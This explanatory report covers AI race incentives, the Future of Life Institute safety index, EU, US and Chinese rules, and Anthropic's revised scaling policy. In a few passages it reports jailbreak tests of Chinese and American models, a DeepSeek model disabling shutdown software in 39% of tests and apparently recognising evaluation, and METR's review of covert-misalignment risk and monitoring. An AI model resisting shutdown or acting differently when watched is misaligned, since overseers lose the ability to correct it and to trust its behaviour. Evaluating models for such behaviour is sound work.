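The loss from coming second also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a shared disaster can cancel out when each developer compares its options. If B is certain to build, A faces the same 50% risk whether or not it builds too, so A has only the loss from coming second to weigh. If that loss were 1 instead of 10, A should hold back, because holding back would be worth −5.5 to A and building −6.

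Grace notes that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. It matters a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors, so they may want to race when the public would not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A developer has more reason to invest in safety if its safety work also protects its rivals' systems. Grace gives an example in which a rival puts everything into speed and an AI its makers cannot control has a 7% chance of causing doom. Investing fully in safety would reduce the developer's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but this is still its best choice if half of the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. The rival has to use the research for that to happen.

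Fudenberg and Koh give precise conditions for two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which the firms can develop AI, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which racing brings disaster:

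| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not permanent racing |

Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier. In the middle range, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it alone. In one example, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing was about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that cares only about profit would not accept even that small loss.

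Small amounts of cheating can also undo a stag hunt. If players in the experimental race had to play either Safe every time or Unsafe every time, mutual safety would be stable in the 60% and 90% groups. But an opponent who plays Unsafe once and Safe after that finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at very little risk. A player who always plays Safe would lose to this strategy in all three groups. Mutual restraint is therefore more fragile when a slight lead wins everything, as Aschenbrenner fears it might in AI.

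### Can safety pay for itself?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of their model, objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world. Customers also have reasons to pay for safety, because a company will not keep using a coding assistant that deletes its files. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and more useful.

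Suppose the model also includes customers who insist on a safety level of 0.3, so reaching that level doesn't slow a developer down. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the follower then gains nothing by going below 0.3. The leader can raise its safety to 0.5, but no higher, without losing the race. This lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%.

Disaster is also less likely when precautions slow teams down less. For two teams that know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1, halving the speed lost to safety lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest directing research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

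Buyers want precautions that protect themselves more than precautions that protect strangers. Someone paying for a chatbot gains almost nothing from a filter that stops another customer getting help with a pathogen, and may be annoyed when it blocks an innocent question about biology. Buyers also find it hard to tell whether a developer has tested for rare failures. A company that competes on its safety record, hoping rivals will do the same, will find it easiest to sell the precautions that customers notice.

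A developer has its own reason to prevent a catastrophe, which would end its profits along with everyone else's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this motive alone can keep developers restrained if the danger is great enough. But a developer that weighs only its own losses will accept more risk than the public would, and still more if its managers think the danger is small.

There is some evidence that developers already face this conflict. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up by testing its systems for safety. It notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading AI companies in 2024, including members of an OpenAI team working on the control of superhuman AI. They were concerned that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety.

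## How much do safety rules and practices differ between countries?

Safety practices differ more among American companies than between the average American company and the average Chinese one. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index.

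### How the companies scored

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and companies could add to it by answering a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the French developer Mistral did not.

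The experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
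| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The scores partly support this. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade, but the gap between two American companies, Anthropic and xAI, is larger, at 2.01.

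But the four highest scores all belong to American companies, so nationality has some relevance. The even spread of failures is also partly luck, since xAI missed a D- by only 0.05. Mistral was the only European company in the index, so the index is weak evidence about Europe. The institute did not grade Moonshot AI, which makes the strongest Chinese open-weight model.

### What the grades reward

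A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score badly in this index. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report or judge how well they protect their models from theft. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

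The effect is clearest in risk assessment, where the experts looked for published tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, for example, describes how nine biology and two chemistry experts tested what help the model would give with known weapons. Z.ai got an F, and its report on GLM-5 presents a cybersecurity score only as a measure of the model's ability.

In the current harms category, which includes safety benchmarks and real incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba scored one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind but above Meta and xAI. So the two Chinese companies lag least in the category that depends most on how their products behave. DeepSeek did poorly on both counts.

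The grades also reflect the experts' own concerns. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Some of the experts' priorities count against the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, and all four have weakened their promises to pause. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work in particular.

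Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that assume the developer runs the model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no tests for dangerous capabilities, which a developer can run before releasing any kind of model.

The more careful AI companies are careful only compared with the rest of the industry. The best company earned a C+, and none got above a D+ for existential safety. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

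### What the law requires before a release

The European Union, the United States and China all let companies train powerful models without a permit. The main safety duties they impose begin when a developer prepares to release a model, or shortly before.

| Law or policy | Who has duties | Main duties before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
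| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal policy | No general duty | None | None specific to AI safety |
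| China's generative AI rules | Companies offering AI services to the public | Register algorithms, assess security, label AI-generated content | ¥50 million or 5% of turnover, suspension, loss of licence, prosecution |

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, even if training is still under way. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies comply, calls for tests at least as good as the state of the art. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute set by the threshold, but the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

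California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits.

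All the American duties that the Future of Life Institute lists come from states. Federal officials have relied on voluntary commitments and on powers meant for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. It later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. The suspension was a stronger intervention than anything in SB 53, but an order against one model does not establish in advance which tests other developers must run.

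China has the most direct controls on release. Companies must complete filings and security assessments before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and regulators can remove a service from app stores or shut it down. Government standards explain how to do the assessment. They are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.

These controls mostly address different dangers from those that worry the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. China's first national AI security standards dealt with current harms instead of emerging frontier risks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as dangerous capabilities,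 but its testing section requires evaluations only for cyberattacks. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

Chinese courts may also put some pressure on developers after harm has occurred. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court under which a company is liable for harm from AI software only if it was at fault. Official commentary adds that developers owe more care when their systems act more autonomously.

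Which country is strictest therefore depends on the danger. A Chinese company must assess a chatbot's security before launching it, but no binding national rule requires it to check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A large Californian company must publish what it finds about that risk, but SB 53 lets it release the model whatever the findings. The EU comes closest to requiring companies both to test for the risk and to act on the results.

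### Safety frameworks in China

All five American companies in the index have published their own safety frameworks, but Mistral and the three Chinese companies have not. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested more in private. SemiAnalysis did not count Western releases in the same way, and the 857 probably include many minor models that few companies anywhere would test for catastrophic risks.

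At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from China and other countries pledged to write frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, although compliance was patchy worldwide.

One explanation is that Chinese companies follow the state's lead. The Future of Life Institute says they often adapt to draft rules and official guidance long before these become binding, so they have less reason to write their own policies. Its experts criticised leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity" towards highly advanced AI. The explanation works better for content rules, where the state gives detailed instructions, than for catastrophic risks, where it has not yet issued binding ones.

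Official guidance on those risks is becoming more explicit. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a safety framework every year since 2024. Version 2.0 covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended a national system for safety assessments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this recommendation notable but warned that the science of measuring AI safety was immature, in China and elsewhere. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and might advance faster than people can foresee or control. The same document makes innovation the first priority and carries no penalties.

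In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to write the most detailed Chinese framework for catastrophic risk. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the accompanying tests. The framework resembles the American developers' policies, but it comes from researchers who do not run the companies whose models they test.

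Some Chinese companies have begun to take precautions of their own. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot limited Kimi's help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance set up a safety department (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). A staged release gives defenders some time, but users can still remove limits like Moonshot's from an open-weight model.

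### Tests of the models themselves

Several organisations have compared Chinese and American models. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with tasks such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

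Z.ai did considerably better the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack but came with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

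The design of the test accounts for some of this gap. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters, but it ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters. Someone who downloads an open-weight model would use it that way, but customers of Z.ai's own service might get different results. The comparison therefore reflects both how carefully a company trains its model and whether it releases the weights.

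CAISI is also an agency of a government that regards China as a rival, yet it credited GLM-5.2 with better safeguards than other Chinese models, which makes its findings more believable. Anthropic's researchers got past the safeguards of the next version, GLM-5.3, much more easily. Results like these depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses.

Chinese testers have less reason to favor American companies, and some of their findings are similar. In late 2025, Concordia AI tested models from 15 developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80, with higher scores meaning safer models. Only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test, which measured whether they state what they believe, and 30% scored below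 50. By May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's results in 2025 were more reassuring, as no model it tested had crossed a red line. But the laboratory develops models itself and helped set the red lines, so this result deserves less weight than a comparison on a shared scale.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model in October 2026 without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports the results. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model was safer than DeepSeek's earlier ones in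 several respects, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might act differently in ordinary use. Fangcun did not test any Western models.

Some well-known comparisons measure models' abilities rather than their developers' caution. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when CAISI and AISI tested its cyberattack skills in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI cautioned that Kimi's figure came from a single set of 41 tasks. A model with weaker cyberattack skills is less dangerous whether or not its developer took any precautions.

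### Who is being reckless?

Chinese officials and commentators tend to see the danger elsewhere. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the authorities consider closed American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, national security risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers defend open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. At Davos in 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

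American warnings about Chinese AI meet with suspicion in China. In 2026, a Chinese magazine translated a report on the subject by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The magazine's introduction, which appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), dismisses the alleged threats as arguments for suppressing China.

Advanced cyberattack skills have spread from Anthropic's Mythos Preview to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. People can reasonably blame either Anthropic for building such a system or Z.ai for releasing one to everybody, depending on which step they consider reckless.

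Safety scores vary widely between companies in the same country, so neither the United States nor China is well described as a "less cautious jurisdiction." Anthropic and xAI operate under the same American laws but are at opposite ends of the American scores. In China, Z.ai scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, whose law has the most demanding requirements for developers on catastrophic risk.

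Countries still matter in two ways. First, Chinese developers publish less about catastrophic risks and give away more of their strongest models, and their government has not yet required them to do otherwise. Second, laws can change such practices. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, including the one that later failed, all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

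## Have the developers with the best safety reputations kept their promises?

The developers with the best safety reputations have kept some of their promises, but not the most demanding one, which was to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies that did best in the AI Safety Index, have all weakened or dropped that pledge. The experts who graded them for the Future of Life Institute called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Anthropic's policy shows the change most clearly because the company has publicly rewritten its promise several times since 2023.

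### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first voluntary safety framework from a frontier developer, and the 2023 version included a pause commitment. The policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, the level for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, includes filters and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

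Anthropic's promise had an exception for careless rivals from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, it would also press the US government to regulate.

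In 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to its promise to pause, which in 2023 had required a bad actor, to cover an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. From then on, the promise depended on how Anthropic's rivals behaved, but the exception was in a footnote and many people thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Some critics recall Anthropic employees telling them outright that the policy was binding.

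The policy did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic interpreted the evidence cautiously and switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, although it could not show that its models were dangerous enough to need them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

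Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the 2026 version, thinks Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to get around without the written requirement. The work needed help from many departments that had other priorities, and a public standard gave them a common goal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed its lead.

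### What Anthropic dropped and added

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently in July.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the exception for careless rivals applies | Free to pause, but must delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or stronger |
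| Theft by state-backed hackers | Much stronger security at higher thresholds | Much stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Security projects, closer monitoring and published reports |
| Public reporting | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers the riskiest internal models |
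| Future plans | Loosely defined higher safety levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept every protection it already had in place. What it gave up were promises about protections it had not yet built.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective-action problem, in which a group does badly when each member acts alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

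Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced version 3.0. It said that ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that nobody can yet reliably protect a model from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

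Karnofsky says more bluntly that a long voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, and he wishes the original had not so strongly implied a promise of one. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the security those thresholds required ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He expected that a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

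Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Staff who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold might halt the business, so they had a reason to conclude that it had not. This is a serious problem whenever a company tests its own products and stands to lose from a bad result. But Anthropic could also have solved it by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

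The collective-action argument does not fully explain the rewrite, because the 2024 exception already covered careless rivals. Williams and Freund reply that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little danger, even when they added a lot. The current policy replaces the promise to stop with a duty to explain why Anthropic is continuing, and it still lets the company make that argument. If the company does, it must publish a report that compares it with its competitors and describes what it has done to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees described below, must approve the report.

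Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to partly approve of it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have been a convincing warning, while a report that admits high risk but defends a release would get much less attention. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. They think Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action will work.

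They changed their minds partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a commitment it would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer explains in such a structured way why it went ahead, and because a model can be dangerous inside a company before any customer uses it.

Anthropic has met at least one of its new goals early. It planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that was as good as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it did this in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward schemes run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.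 Karnofsky wanted ambitious but achievable goals, and a company can meet such goals on time without getting close to the level of safety it thinks the industry needs.

### When Anthropic would still hold back

An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
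| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does |
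| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The bar for "highly capable" is very high. Either the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must make two years' progress in one, probably because of automated research. For example, if AI normally improved ninefold in a year, it would have to improve 81-fold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

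Neither promise to delay covers the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. If Anthropic and one careless rival both had highly capable models, Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and its competitors would not all be safe. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out.

Conditional promises like these make sense in a stag hunt. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it admits it will often lack that information. If all developers made the same promise and waited for the same evidence, they might never hold back, even if all of them were willing to.

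*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose in November 2026 to delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to improve alignment (how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values) and make the parameters harder to steal. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

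The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule that forces it to. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if slowing down required a large sacrifice, because its model led the rankings at the time and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days.

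### What rival policies allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what other companies do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

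Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, was looser than OpenAI's policy, which makes an exception only if a rival releases something dangerous. Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, with no particular event required. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would do little good unless everyone used them.

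The weakest-link problem is a sound reason for these clauses. But each company judges the effect of its own decision, and if one developer lowers its safeguards because of a careless rival, the next can cite both as examples.

The two clauses predate Anthropic's version 3.0, so the rewrite did not cause them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helped to develop these policies, suggested such exceptions in 2023. It wanted any company that used one to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. The exceptions have become more common than that kind of disclosure. Axios observed in July 2026 that the voluntary system was starting to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

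### An outside check on Anthropic's claims

Risk Reports are more useful if someone independent can test them. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about the danger that a model with access to important systems might pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was low as of July.

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misbehaviour across many situations is very unlikely. It supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, a study of how it trained its current models, and direct tests. It also argues that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm if something did go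 wrong.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted the safeguards or the training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

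Anthropic deserves some credit because it gave a critic access to unpublished material, and the critic published an unfavorable verdict. But limited ability will become a less convincing reason to think models are safe as they get stronger, and METR doubted the evidence that would have to replace it.

The current policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Anthropic began trial reviews before it had to. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

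### What staff and trustees can do

Outside reviewers depend on company insiders speaking frankly to them, which can be risky. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but the researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety.

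Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real concern. It would help to know what the researchers disclosed, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI has punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

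California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who manage serious AI risks and report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act. It does not protect conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

Some protections in Anthropic's policy are more detailed than the law requires. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

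Anthropic must show each Risk Report in full to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, everyone with regular security clearance saw the full reports. Anthropic then restricted access because, it said, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The change makes leaks less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

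Researchers can also influence companies by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents this as central to the race to the top, in which developers copy or exceed each other's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's strategy and does not name the practices. This influence is plausible while a few experts are in high demand, though it favours practices that recruits care about and can see from outside.

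Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Resignations warn the public, but they also leave fewer critics inside the company.

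The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than any employee. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to sell shares, the trustees elect a majority of the board and cannot directly hold company stock. Since April 2026, they have also had the right to regular risk briefings, as well as the powers over outside reviews described above.

These powers have limits. Anthropic must consult the Trust when it changes its safety policy, but only the board has to approve the change. Fortune reported that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing the directors the Trust chooses, and that Anthropic can amend the Trust's powers. The Trust's strongest power is therefore to replace directors who ignore it. That could change the company's direction over months, but it is poorly suited to stopping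 a particular training run.

### Bad faith, competition or changed beliefs?

Companies might weaken a promise because they never meant to keep it, because competition made it too hard to keep, or because they changed their minds about what safety required. A company that never meant to keep its promise needs a rule it cannot rewrite. A company under competitive pressure needs its rivals to follow the same rule, and one that has honestly changed its mind may only need better tests.

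The best evidence of bad faith would be records from 2023 and 2024 showing that Anthropic's leaders expected to abandon its commitment to pause while telling recruits and investors that it was binding. Outsiders mainly have people's recollections. Anthropic published its exception to the commitment from the beginning, which counts against outright deception, and it put a lot of work into ASL-3 filters that it could not prove were necessary. But it recruits on its reputation for responsibility, so it benefited from a misunderstanding it did not correct.

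If competition explains why a company drops safeguards, it should drop only those that would let rivals overtake it. Anthropic's record fits this fairly well, although it acted on a forecast, since by its own account no careless rival had yet forced the choice. Such a company should also welcome the old restrictions back once they bind everyone. Amodei now proposes laws that would require risk assessments for internal training runs, independent audits and limits on using AI to build more capable AI. He gives up little by supporting an outline, and his support would be more convincing if he backed a strict bill that somebody else had written and that was likely to pass.

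A company that changes its rules because it is learning should sometimes make them stricter, and it should be able to point to new evidence when it loosens them. Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. In October 2024, it decided that a model reaching its original threshold for copying itself and surviving on its own did not need ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

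The timing of another change looks worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by a few employees. That is reasonable, although a single thief could also cause it by publishing the model's parameters. An internal analysis written in the final weeks before the deadline would suggest that Anthropic had fitted the standard to what it could manage, while a much earlier one would suggest that it had changed the standard because of something it had learned.

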